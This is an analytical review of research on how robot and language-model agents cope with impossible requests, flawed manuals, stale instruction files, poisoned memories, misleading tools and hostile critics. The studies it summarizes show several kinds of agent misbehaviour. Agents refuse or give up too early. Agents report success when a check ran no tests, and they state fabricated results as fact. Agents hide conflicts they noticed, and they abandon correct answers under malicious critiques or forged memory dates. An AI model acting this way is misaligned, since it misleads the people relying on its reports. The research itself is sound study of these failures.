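When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. A standard policy of this kind can output only movements, so it has no way to report that the bottle is missing. The navigation agents have a stop action, but it signals arrival, so an agent that gives up looks the same as one that stops because it predicts it has reached the goal.

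*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) sorts the requests a robot should decline into eight categories. These include requests that involve a missing object, are ambiguous ("Hand me my favorite drink" when several drinks are on the table), are physically impossible, contradict themselves, or need an ability the robot lacks. Others rest on a false premise, such as a request to close a drawer that is already closed. The right response depends on the problem, so the robot can ask its owner which drink he wants but doesn't need to do anything about the closed drawer.

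Developers have begun to train agents to refuse defective instructions. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, built a dataset of over 14,000 samples that includes six kinds of defective instruction, such as unsafe and physically impossible ones. Their policy puts a vision-language model above the network that moves the robot arm, and this model can reject a request before the arm starts moving.

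Refusing too easily is also a fault. *VLN-NF* (2026) sends navigation agents to look for objects that aren't there and gives them an extra action, NOT-FOUND. Just adding the action and training by imitation can make an agent give up too early. One glance into a kitchen isn't enough to rule out a plate, so the agent has to search before refusing. Wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones because most requests are possible. If 5 in 100 requests were impossible and a robot wrongly refused 10% of the others, it would turn down more than nine feasible tasks to avoid at most five impossible ones.

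Agents built on language models can at least report doubt. In the Opus 5.5 run in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, 15 of the 18 failures ended with a message that the agent couldn't confirm its arrival, and only one ended with a claim of success. In one case, however, GPT-6 Astra reported arrival 14.5 metres from the goal after seeing a fireplace and pale seats like those in its instruction. Both examples involved ordinary instructions rather than impossible ones. A warning at the end also comes too late if the robot has already done something it can't undo.

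### From simulated to physical robots

In simulation, an experimenter can return every object and joint to exactly the same position, change only the instruction, and repeat this hundreds of times, which is difficult with a real robot. Any systematic difference in behaviour then comes from the instruction. Simulation therefore provides good evidence that a particular policy is insensitive to its instructions, and good evidence for comparing policies under identical conditions.

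The percentages are much less likely to carry over to people's homes. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved very slightly, which rewards memorized movements. Taioli and colleagues put an error into every altered instruction, but in practice the drop in performance depends on how often people give wrong directions. A simulated test also counts all failures equally, whether the robot hands someone the wrong soup or bleach.

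Jiang and colleagues repeated the swapped-instruction test with real robots in six scenes. When they requested a different object, π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of trials and the original one in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%. These results are close to the simulated ones, so the insensitivity to instructions isn't an artefact of the simulator.

The physical robots had the same kind of training as the simulated ones, though. Jiang and colleagues examined π0.5's internal representations in simulation and found that instructions naming the same object clustered together before fine-tuning, but that the middle layers grouped instructions mainly by scene afterwards. They don't claim that this change causes the failure, but it fits the explanation that the policy fails because each training scene came with one task. If that explanation is right, someone who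 fine-tunes a capable general policy at home on one chore per room could cause the same failure and not notice until they asked for a different chore.

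## Language-model agents given flawed guidance before they start

An agent given a correct goal and a faulty manual can potentially notice that the manual is wrong. Fu and colleagues built a benchmark called MIRAGE to test whether prompted language models do. In most of their tests, agents did worse with faulty guidance than with perfect guidance, but better than with no guidance. False details pushed success below the no-guidance level in three of ten comparisons, but two of those gaps are small enough to be noise, and the paper's appendix contradicts the third.

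### Four faults in three small worlds

In the navigation world, the agent has to reach a house or other destination in a village of 12 by 12 squares, and sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. In the cooking world, it collects ingredients from a farm, a store and several harbours, then serves a dish that must match the recipe exactly. In the game, it gathers materials over several levels and crafts a weapon to defeat a final boss. The weapon's damage depends on its element and the type of monster (electricity does double damage to a water monster, for example). The agent starts with only slightly more health than a perfect plan requires.

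| Fault | Example | How the agent could cope |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The recipe doesn't say where the ingredients are | Search the farm, store and harbours |
| Incorrect | The crafting recipe names a wrong component | Use a command that lists the valid recipes |
| Misaligned | The farm no longer has a crop that the guide sends the agent to harvest | Buy it in the store |
| Underspecified | The guide lists the materials but not where to find them | Explore each level |

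To keep every task solvable, the program first works out a solution and writes a perfect guide from it, then adds the fault. If roadworks cut off the destination, the program moves the roadworks or generates a new map. The tasks can still be hard. Five people tried a sample of them, and without guidance they reached the destination 44% of the time and won the game 33% of the time.

### Is faulty guidance worse than none?

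The tables show the percentage of tasks that each of five models completed in the ReAct format, with one attempt per task. The last column shows the withheld-language condition (W in the earlier notation).

| Navigation | Perfect | Incorrect | Misaligned | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85 | 72 | 75 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 19 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58 | 24 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38 | 12 | 17 | 1 |
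| Qwen3-235B | 58 | 31 | 36 | 32 |
| Humans | 96 | 72 | 78 | 44 |

| Game | Perfect | Incomplete | Underspecified | Misaligned | Incorrect | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 48 | 52 | 42 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46 | 28 | 22 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45 | 17 | 15 | 28 | 19 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44 | 11 | 2 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 32 | 39 | 42 | 26 | 8 |
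| Humans | 61 | 67 | 83 | 78 | 44 | 33 |

(The models' misaligned scores in navigation are averages of the seven results in the appendix. The main text of the paper gives 65, 24, 28, 15 and 31, which is what the same seven results come to if their sum is divided by eight.)

With 100 tasks per condition, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 6.5 points. A gap smaller than about 13 points could therefore plausibly be due to chance. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate was 42 points higher with incorrect directions than with no directions, which is far above that threshold. Its 4-point deficit in the game and Qwen3-235B's 1-point deficit in navigation are both below it.

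The remaining model, GPT-4o mini, scored 19% with incorrect directions and 32% with none, a 13-point gap that is just wide enough to count. But the appendix gives it 38% with wrong distances and 23% with wrong turns, which averages about 30%, close to its score with no guidance. The two tables agree on incorrect directions for the other four models, so one of GPT-4o mini's figures is probably wrong, and the paper doesn't show which.

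The uncertainty is also larger than this calculation implies. Every GPT-4.1 mini score in the appendix is an even number, which suggests that each condition had 50 tasks instead of 100. The model's score with the perfect game plan has a standard error of 18 points across random seeds. That is nearly three times what 50 independent tasks would give, so tasks generated from the same seed must have tended to succeed or fail together.

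The misaligned condition closes roads or removes crops, while the agent without guidance works in the original world, so some of the loss may come from a harder task. However, the incorrect directions contain help that some of the correct ones lack, which can make flawed guidance look less harmful. Fu and colleagues added landmarks to them, such as a house at the corner where the agent should turn, so that it could catch the error. GPT-4.1 mini completed 64% of tasks with correct directions that said only at which junction to turn, and 76% with wrong junction counts plus landmarks.

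When the guidance gave correct distances ("Move forward 3 tiles"), an agent only had to follow the list, and all five models succeeded at least 90% of the time. When some distances were wrong by one tile, success fell to 68% for GPT-4.1 mini and to between 13% and 38% for the other four, even with the landmarks.

Every Cooking condition includes guidance, because the recipe defines the dish. Faulty guidance had little effect on GPT-4.1 mini in Cooking, where it scored 98% with perfect guidance and at least 91% with each type of fault, but Llama 3 70B fell from 78% to 40% when the guidance was misaligned.

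Fu and colleagues suggest that imperfect guidance may help people by making them more attentive, since human players won more often with vague plans (83%) than with perfect ones (61%). However, the percentages look like fractions of 18, and if there were 18 attempts per condition, the 22-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. The firmer result is that people did better with every kind of flawed guidance than they did with none.

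### What the break-even values mean

For incorrect guidance, the break-even formula r* = (W − B)/(A − B) gives GPT-4o mini a value of (32 − 19)/(63 − 19), or about 30%, in navigation. The value is (16 − 12)/(70 − 12), or about 7%, for GPT-4.1 mini in the game and about 4% for Qwen3-235B in navigation. In the other seven combinations of model and world, r* is negative, so on these figures the agent does better with the guidance than without it, even if all of it is faulty.

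These values are rough. From sampling error alone, the 30% has a standard error of about 13 points, and the 7% has a standard error of about 8 points. Using the appendix's figures instead lowers GPT-4o mini's value from 30% to 5%.

Taken at face value, a break-even point of 7% means that the owner of this agent should give it the manual even if nine in ten manuals contain a false recipe. The break-even point is low mainly because the agent is nearly helpless without guidance, like the invented Robot 2, which waited for hints. It doesn't show that the agent is robust to false recipes, which lowered its score from 70 points with perfect plans to 12. If a better model won half its games unaided, but still won 70% with a true plan and 12% with a false recipe, its break-even point would be 66%.

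The values also apply only to the faults that Fu and colleagues introduced. Most of these are small and resemble honest mistakes, such as a distance that is wrong by one tile, which leaves the rest of the route intact. Directions written to get the agent lost would contain worse errors.

### Web tasks

The fourth part of MIRAGE has 450 tasks on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. Fu and colleagues completed each task themselves, turned their clicks into step-by-step guidance and then damaged it. They tested GPT-4o, and the table gives its success rates in percent.

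| Website | Perfect | One step missing | Casual rewording | Steps merged | Buttons renamed | Page responds late | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum (Reddit) | 86.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 35.2 | 11.4 |
| Online shop | 62.1 | 38.6 | 44.3 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 37.1 | 32.1 |
| Shop administration | 43.8 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| GitLab | 57.3 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 35.4 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 26.0 |

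All twenty scores with faulty guidance are higher than the score with no guidance, though some of the differences are tiny. In shop administration, GPT-4o scored 3.6 points higher with guidance containing three faults than with none, and the standard error was about 5 points. The improvement on the forum was much clearer, but the agent there depended heavily on having a full list of steps. Leaving out one step lowered its success rate by about 50 percentage points.

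These faults barely test how agents handle false statements. The closest is a renamed button, such as "All Orders" for "Orders", which did the least damage on every site. Another fault, a page that loads late, doesn't involve language.

In a separate test on the forum, Fu and colleagues removed 25%, 50% or all of the steps from the guidance. With half of them gone, GPT-4o sometimes did worse than with no guidance. The remaining steps are correct, but an agent that takes them as a complete list will look for a button on a page it hasn't reached yet, while an agent with no list starts from the page in front of it. The result appears only in a chart, and GPT-4o completed only about 12 of 105 forum tasks without guidance, so the drop below that level involves just a few tasks.

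### Failing to notice, and noticing without recovering

In one navigation task, the agent walks through a village in winter using a guide written in summer. According to the guide, it should turn left at a group of green firs and some dense red bushes. When the agent reaches the right spot, it sees firs and bushes covered in snow. It doesn't consider that the season may have changed, and reasons that it should keep walking until it finds the pattern described in the guide.

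In the cooking example, the agent goes wrong later. It follows the guide to the farm for corn, but the corn isn't ripe. It then goes to the store and sees raw corn on sale, but decides not to buy it because the guide lists the farm as the source of corn. Instead, it starts on the other ingredients and waits. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the agent had already seen that the guide was wrong and could have bought the corn at the store.

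The winter map did little harm overall. With landmark directions, the five models averaged 52% in both summer and winter. Closed roads did far more harm. Agents with exact distances averaged 96% on open roads and 24% when roadworks blocked the route. Snow changes how a landmark looks, but the planned route still works. When a road is closed, the agent has to find a new route, and most of these models were poor at doing that by themselves. The exception was GPT-4.1 mini, which still reached 82% with the road closed.

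GPT-4.1 mini won only 12% of the games in which it was given a false crafting recipe, even though it could have used a game command to list every valid recipe at any time. Fu and colleagues also tested Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes down what went wrong after a failure and starts the same task again, up to three times. With the false recipe, the win rate stayed at 12%, and it rose by at most six points in any condition. An agent that blames its own execution for the failure will presumably try the same recipe again more carefully.

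Splitting the work between a planner and an executor lowered performance. Even with perfect guidance, GPT-4.1 mini's navigation score fell from 85% to 56%, so the agents' problem was probably not a lack of long-range planning.

### Warning the agent

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent that its guidance may be flawed. In the prompt, Fu and colleagues described the kind of fault to expect and included an example of an agent recovering from it. They don't name the model used in this test.

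| Condition | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distances | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong distances | 22% | 16% |
| Correct distances, road closed | 8% | 6% |
| Correct landmarks | 46% | 43% |
| Summer landmarks, winter map | 33% | 30% |
| Perfect cooking guidance | 65% | 58% |
| Ingredients missing from the kitchen | 48% | 60% |

The warning helped only when ingredients had been used up or had spoiled. In those cases the agent can see exactly what is wrong and can fix it by fetching more. A warning that distances may be wrong doesn't identify which ones are, and an agent that doubts all of them has no better information to use. When the cooking guidance was perfect, the warned agent second-guessed correct instructions.

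If the cooking figures are exact, the warning adds 12 points when ingredients are missing and subtracts 7 when the guidance is perfect, so it helps overall only if ingredients are missing in more than 37% (7/19) of tasks. Neither change is much larger than the sampling error for 100 tasks.

Warnings may work better when they specify which source to trust. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu with coding agents whose instruction files specified a different style from the one in the existing code. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices, but adding one sentence that told them to prioritize the existing code reversed this.

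Stronger models also seem to make better use of a warning. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests a similar remedy on agents that write data-processing programs, though it doesn't involve faulty guidance. A paragraph warning that data may arrive late or twice cut the failure rate of Claude Opus 5 from 16.7% to zero. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5, it cut the share of silently wrong results from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised the share of crashes from 9% to 37%, because the agent added strict checks that stopped its programs. A crash is usually better than an unnoticed wrong answer, but it still leaves the task unfinished.

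### Stale files and newer coding agents

The models in MIRAGE date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so its percentages don't describe current agents. The closest newer evidence comes from programming, where developers keep standing guidance for agents in files such as AGENTS.md. These files go out of date when the code changes and nobody edits them.

Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated lines of guidance from active projects: a command for running tests, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. They planted 22 bugs and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to fix them in 732 runs, with the line left outdated, corrected or removed. The agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line, 240 with the corrected line and 242 with no line.

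The agents often followed the stale guidance, using the outdated test path in 78 of 80 runs and the outdated procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the outdated code location, because no task needed it. When a path did not exist, they usually found the right one within a few steps. Sonnet needed about two extra actions per run with the stale test command (7.8 against 5.8), and just as many with the line removed. Stale guidance was therefore no worse than no guidance in effort as well as success.

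The success rates don't reflect a more worrying problem, which is that agents sometimes checked their repairs without running any tests. The stale command ran none, but the way the agents shortened its output made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, its first check of its repair tested nothing. Agents mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 of the 133 runs that used a stale path, and none corrected the file, so the next agent would meet the same fault.

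Conditions favoured this good result. A missing folder produces an error, which is much easier to notice than a wrong distance or a bad recipe. The bugs were also easy enough that agents fixed almost all of them without the line, so guidance could do little to help or harm.

A false rule can do more harm when following it produces no error. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better coding practice in 100% of cases when a written standard agreed with it, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard prescribed a worse practice. At these rates, a standard must be right more than 33% of the time to be better than none. However, a written standard is partly an order from the project's owners, so an agent that follows one it would not have chosen may be doing what they want.

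The effect of a faulty file also depends on the model. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and programs that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. They repaired contradictions in the skills for 49 tasks and tested three models before and after the repairs. The models read the faulty skill in nearly all runs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because it followed the fault in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. Repairing the skills raised their average scores by 0.136, 0.085 and 0.023, respectively.

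Guidance in the request can also mislead coding agents. People who report a bug often add a guess about its cause, and *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that accept a plausible but wrong guess even when the program's behaviour contradicts it.

Faults like these are common, but their frequency can't simply be compared with a break-even value. Fan and colleagues found at least one contradiction in 67.4% of the skills they collected from GitHub. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56% of the opening instructions in 100 real coding sessions left out something the task turned out to need. Such counts overstate the danger because a fault does nothing until a task depends on it, as the outdated code location shows. Success rates, however, can understate the danger. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) removes or contradicts details in office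 tasks, and several models got apparently correct results by guessing values that they should have checked with the user.

### Memories as guidance

Some agents start each task with a list of lessons that the agent or a second model drew from earlier tasks. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested several of these memory systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and looked for tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it.

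Such failures are hard to attribute to memory, because an agent's behavior varies from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. The older memory systems failed a similar or larger share. Task-by-task comparisons of an agent's success with and without guidance need this kind of rerun to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for harm from the guidance.

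Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language-model judge traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. In 70 of these cases the lesson was false, and in most of the others the agent applied a true lesson in the wrong situation or misused it. One false lesson was that a household task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp, although the record of the original attempt contradicted this.

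Most of the harm from flawed guidance doesn't show in average scores. ExpeL, a memory system, averaged 80.3 over eight sets of tasks, compared with 79.5 for no memory, but scored 4.3 points lower than no memory on customer-service tasks for a shop. When Lee and colleagues linked each lesson to the record it came from and asked the agent to check doubtful lessons, it averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without links. The agent also failed fewer of the tasks it usually solved, 4.5% instead of 6.5%.

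Deliberately harmful skills did surprisingly little damage in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). On 30 tasks with everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time with no stored skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones. At those rates, the agent would break even if its stored skills were useful 15% of the time and harmful otherwise. This estimate is rough, because the 3-point gap between harmful skills and none is only about one task.

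Accuracy falls most when old notes look up to date. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an old note listing Room A. Without the note, the models chose correctly at least 98% of the time. The table shows how often they followed the note.

| Model size (parameters) | Plain outdated note | Note made to look as current as possible |
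|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to zero. A date only one day later than the calendar entry's produced most of the effect, and a separate test showed that the larger models read the dates correctly. Preferring the newer of two notes is sensible, and a person might do the same, but it makes an agent's ability to weigh its sources depend on labels that anyone with write access to its memory can set.

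Agents also make the opposite mistake of failing to act on correct information. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memories supplied to an agent included the correct, latest value in 55 difficult episodes, and the agent failed to act on it in 25.

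## Language-model agents given unreliable feedback while they work

Unlike the text of a manual, feedback depends on what the agent does. If one bad search result makes an agent look up the wrong person, the next result will be about the wrong person even if the search tool is working again. Language-model agents get most of their feedback from tools, such as search engines and calculators, and from critics, usually a second language model that comments on a draft answer. Feedback from either source can make an agent perform worse than it would with no feedback.

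### One search tool, three kinds of result

Zhang and colleagues gave agents the same tools but varied whether the tools returned accurate results, misleading results or none. The agent had up to eight steps to search a small Wikipedia-like collection, look up text on a page and submit an answer. On HotpotQA it answered questions that need facts from more than one page, and on FEVER it judged whether claims were true. The HotpotQA score measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

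In the misleading condition, each search returned a paragraph from another page in the question's collection. A smaller test used arithmetic word problems and a calculator that shifted whole-number results by about 10%. The calculator gave the same false result if the agent repeated the calculation. The last column of the table applies the break-even formula.

| Task and model | Accurate (A) | None (W) | Misleading (B) | Break-even reliability |
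|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 27% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 61% |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

Every agent did worse with misleading search results than with none, though the gap for Llama on HotpotQA is under three points. GPT-4o has the highest break-even value, 79%, because it can answer many of the questions without searching. If its search tool returned the right pages in fewer than 79% of episodes and wrong ones in the rest, it would do better without the tool. A stronger tool can be worth using even if it misleads the agent more often. When the search could return exactly the pages needed, Qwen2.5-7B's score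 with accurate results rose to 54.9 and its break-even value fell to 36%.

The agent without evidence needs the same tools and step limit because working in the loop can itself lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B got 73 of 300 questions right when asked directly, but 60 when it had tools that returned no evidence. Using the direct answers as the baseline would therefore have overstated the harm done by misleading results. Llama's score of 2.9 may also reflect a tendency to keep searching instead of answering. If so, its break-even value is low for the same reason as that of the invented Robot 2, which waited for hints.

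The misleading results were genuine paragraphs about the wrong subject, so the low scores don't show that the agents believed false claims. FEVER allows only three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information), so random guessing would get at least a third right, yet the two models scored 11.0% and 3.1%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o used 7.8 of its eight steps on average. Many agents probably either ran out of steps while searching or concluded that the evidence was insufficient, whereas agents without evidence answered from memory. The calculator test is better evidence of misplaced trust, because the tool returned a specific false number.

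A tool that fails openly seems safer than one that fails quietly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into the tools of four agents that worked with real files and databases. Over 2,100 runs, the agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The share of such wrong answers reached 38% when the tool returned partial data, but when it denied access, the agents mostly reported that they had failed.

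### How one false result spreads

A manager asks an agent to find the shop with the highest sales in March and divide 2% of those sales among its staff as a bonus. Mill Road sold the most, £61,500, and has 12 staff. Station Street sold £39,900. The trajectory below is invented, but it starts from an error described in *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), in which a tool attaches a plausible amount to the wrong store while the source table stays correct.

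| Step | Agent's action | Result | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the top shop | Station Street, £61,500 | No |
| 2 | Look up Station Street's staff | 8 people | Yes |
| 3 | Calculate 2% of £61,500, divided by 8 | £153.75 | Yes |
| 4 | Draft payments to Station Street's staff | 8 payments saved | Yes |

Only the first result is false, but the agent based every later action on it. Eight people wrongly get £153.75 each, when 12 others should have received £102.50 each. By step 4, three accurate results are consistent with the false one, so the record looks more convincing than it did after step 1. Repeating the calculation would only give £153.75 again, but asking for Station Street's own total would return £39,900 and expose the contradiction, if the tool is working again.

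In *When Tools Silently Lie*, retrying was a strong remedy when the tool had corrupted one result. When the tool also corrupted the checks, agents kept adopting wrong answers after checking.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar recovery. In one condition, the first search returned a page on a related but wrong topic and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, close to its 44.8 with accurate results and above the 22.3 it got with none. When every search returned such pages, it scored 9.5. If an agent can search again with working tools, a wrong page left in its context does limited harm.

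Another of their tests is hard to reconcile with this. Corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B's performance. GPT-4o coped with one bad result, and its performance collapsed only when all of them were bad. Perhaps the kind of wrong text matters, since a page on a related topic may help the model write a better second query than an unrelated paragraph would.

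Expressing doubt did not keep the agents from failing. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when its first step contained more hedging words. It could write that it was unsure and then act on the result anyway.

Tool errors do more harm when an agent uses several tools in sequence. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required retrieving a fact and then using it in a calculation. The models got over 98% of the tasks right when both results were correct, but between 20% and 26% when both were corrupted.

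### Critics that object to correct answers

Unlike a false search result, which gives the agent a wrong fact before it answers, a critique can lead the agent to abandon a correct answer it has already given. Ming and colleagues measured how often this happens with their malicious judge, which objects only to correct answers. In most tests the same model acted as both the judge and the answering agent, and the prompt told the answering agent to assess the critique and revise only when warranted.

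This judge does not challenge wrong answers, so the share of correct answers that the agent abandoned equals the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy. The table shows this share for two styles of judge. The first cites invented studies and statistics, and the second uses direct, conversational language meant to create self-doubt.

| Model | School science (ARC): studies / self-doubt | Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande): studies / self-doubt | Graduate science (GPQA): studies / self-doubt |
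|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% / 33% | 38% / 46% | 55% / 39% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30% / 30% | 52% / 60% | 66% / 74% |
| GPT-4o | 45% / 36% | 63% / 54% | 58% / 60% |
| o3-mini | 5% / 12% | 10% / 29% | 27% / 29% |
| o4-mini | 3% / 7% | 7% / 21% | 15% / 21% |

The two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, kept far more of their correct answers. Part of the variation comes from the judges, since each model faced a judge of equal ability. When GPT-4.1 took over as the malicious judge that cites studies, Qwen's accuracy on the school science questions fell from 66.3% to 57.2%.

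The WinoGrande results also show whether the agents change wrong answers more often than correct ones, because each puzzle has two possible answers and any change turns right into wrong or wrong into right. The hypercritical judge objects to every answer. When it cited invented studies, GPT-4o changed about 66% of its wrong answers and 64% of its correct ones, as calculated from the reported results. o4-mini changed 44% of its wrong answers and about 7% of its correct ones, so it was distinguishing between them.

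Objections that give no reasons also lead models to abandon correct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the school science questions fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after objections like "I'm not convinced—this looks incorrect. Can you try again?" Qwen2.5 lost about six points after a bare objection and 27 after one that cited invented studies. o4-mini lost more after bare objections (about five points) than after invented studies (about two). Bare objections may be harder for a reasoning model to reject because they contain no argument it can check and refute.

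The most damaging judges quoted real web pages. Under their critiques, accuracy dropped by more than 50% for most of the models, with o4-mini again the exception. The questions were not typical, because Ming and colleagues kept only those for which a web-searching agent found evidence against the correct answer in all three of its searches. One question was which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The marked answer is plastic bottles, but the critic can quote a source on the petroleum coke that goes into aluminium. An agent that switches to aluminium cans may have been misled about what the question meant, but not about the facts. When the prompt allowed the agents to give several answers or flag the ambiguity, they did so in at most 27% of cases.

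### Judges that can't see the task

Many critics in ordinary use lack information, though few are malicious. A company may ask one model to check another's answers without showing the checker the policy or documents those answers depend on. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had such a "blind" judge comment on a model's answers, had the model revise them, and scored the revised answers with a program or an answer key.

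The main test, IFEval, consists of instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a compulsory keyword. The blind judge saw only the answer on this test. On HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions, it saw the question but not the source text, and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, it saw the working but not the problem. An informed judge saw everything. In a third condition, the model received no critique, only an instruction to revise. The last row gives the effect of an always-correct error report from the program or answer key.

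| After one revision | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval QA: correct | GSM8K: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| "Revise" only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect error report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the model's score fell 14.5 percentage points when it revised using the blind judge's reports and rose 2.5 points when it was only told to revise. The two conditions repaired similar numbers of requirements (90 and 98), but revising with the judge's reports broke 331 that the answers had already met, compared with 56 for revision alone. The model broke 146 of those 331, which the judge's reports never mentioned, while editing something else.

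Each further round lowered the share of requirements met. On a subset of 300 answers, it fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, then more slowly to 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With the revise-only instruction, it rose to 89.9% after three rounds.

Because a judge that can't see the instruction at all is an extreme case, Kumar and colleagues also tested one that saw the user's request but not the requirements on format and wording, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The model still ended 8 points below its starting point. The realistic case on HaluEval QA is less clear, because the score fell 3.7 points with the blind judge and 3.0 with the revise-only instruction, a difference well within noise.

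On GSM8K, telling the model to revise was the most destructive feedback, causing it to break 69 of 265 correct solutions. One explanation is that when revising a piece of writing, the model can check it against the original instructions, such as a word limit, but when revising a finished calculation it has nothing new to check, so the request itself suggests an error. The comparison is also slightly biased against the instruction to revise, because the model revised every answer when given that instruction, but revised only the answers with a reported fault when it had a judge.

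When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, blind reports again lowered scores on all three tests. Informed reports now raised all three, including a 15.7-point gain on HaluEval QA. The harm from blind judges therefore seems more general than the benefit from informed ones. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges could read the agent's whole record, run code and query the database, yet one misleading cue from an earlier screening step led every judge to reverse some of its correct verdicts on every dataset.

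### Ignorance, deference or too much false text

An agent might follow bad feedback for at least three reasons. It may not know enough to recognize that the feedback is wrong. It may defer to whoever disagrees with it, which researchers call sycophancy. Or false text may accumulate in its context until it outweighs everything else. These problems need different remedies because a better source of information would help an agent that lacks knowledge, but an agent that defers needs to hold its position when its source is wrong.

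Ignorance only partly explains why agents repeat false tool results. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second model that summarizes documents, and a program that runs calculations. They changed the relevant fact or number in the tool's output to a plausible wrong one. The agents passed on the corrupted search result in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% of cases where they could usually answer correctly without the tool. For calculations, the two rates were 35.5% and 33.5%. Preferring a search result to memory is sensible when answers change over time, but agents that could usually answer correctly on their own also passed on the corrupted result more than half the time for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after a corrupted search.

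More capable models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted about half of the corrupted results on a smaller set of search questions. They also abandoned 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without a tool.

The models' written reasoning is even stronger evidence that they noticed the errors. When two Qwen models passed a corrupted calculation on to the user, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning at least 88% of the time and written down the correct value at least 64% of the time. Across search and calculation, the models warned the user in their final answers in 4.2% of cases.

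Yang and colleagues studied deference by presenting the same false content to six models in three ways: as a tool's result, as information from the user, and as background text under a heading. The table gives override rates.

| False content | From a tool | From the user | As background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Document summaries | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
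| Calculations | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

For calculations, the middle column has the lowest figures. The models almost never accepted a wrong number from the user, but they accepted the same number from a program in four cases out of ten. This suggests that agents don't follow false content mainly to please the user. They seem to treat the program as an authority on arithmetic. The conditions also differ in whether the agent has tools and in how the conversation runs, so the source of the number may not be the only reason for the gap.

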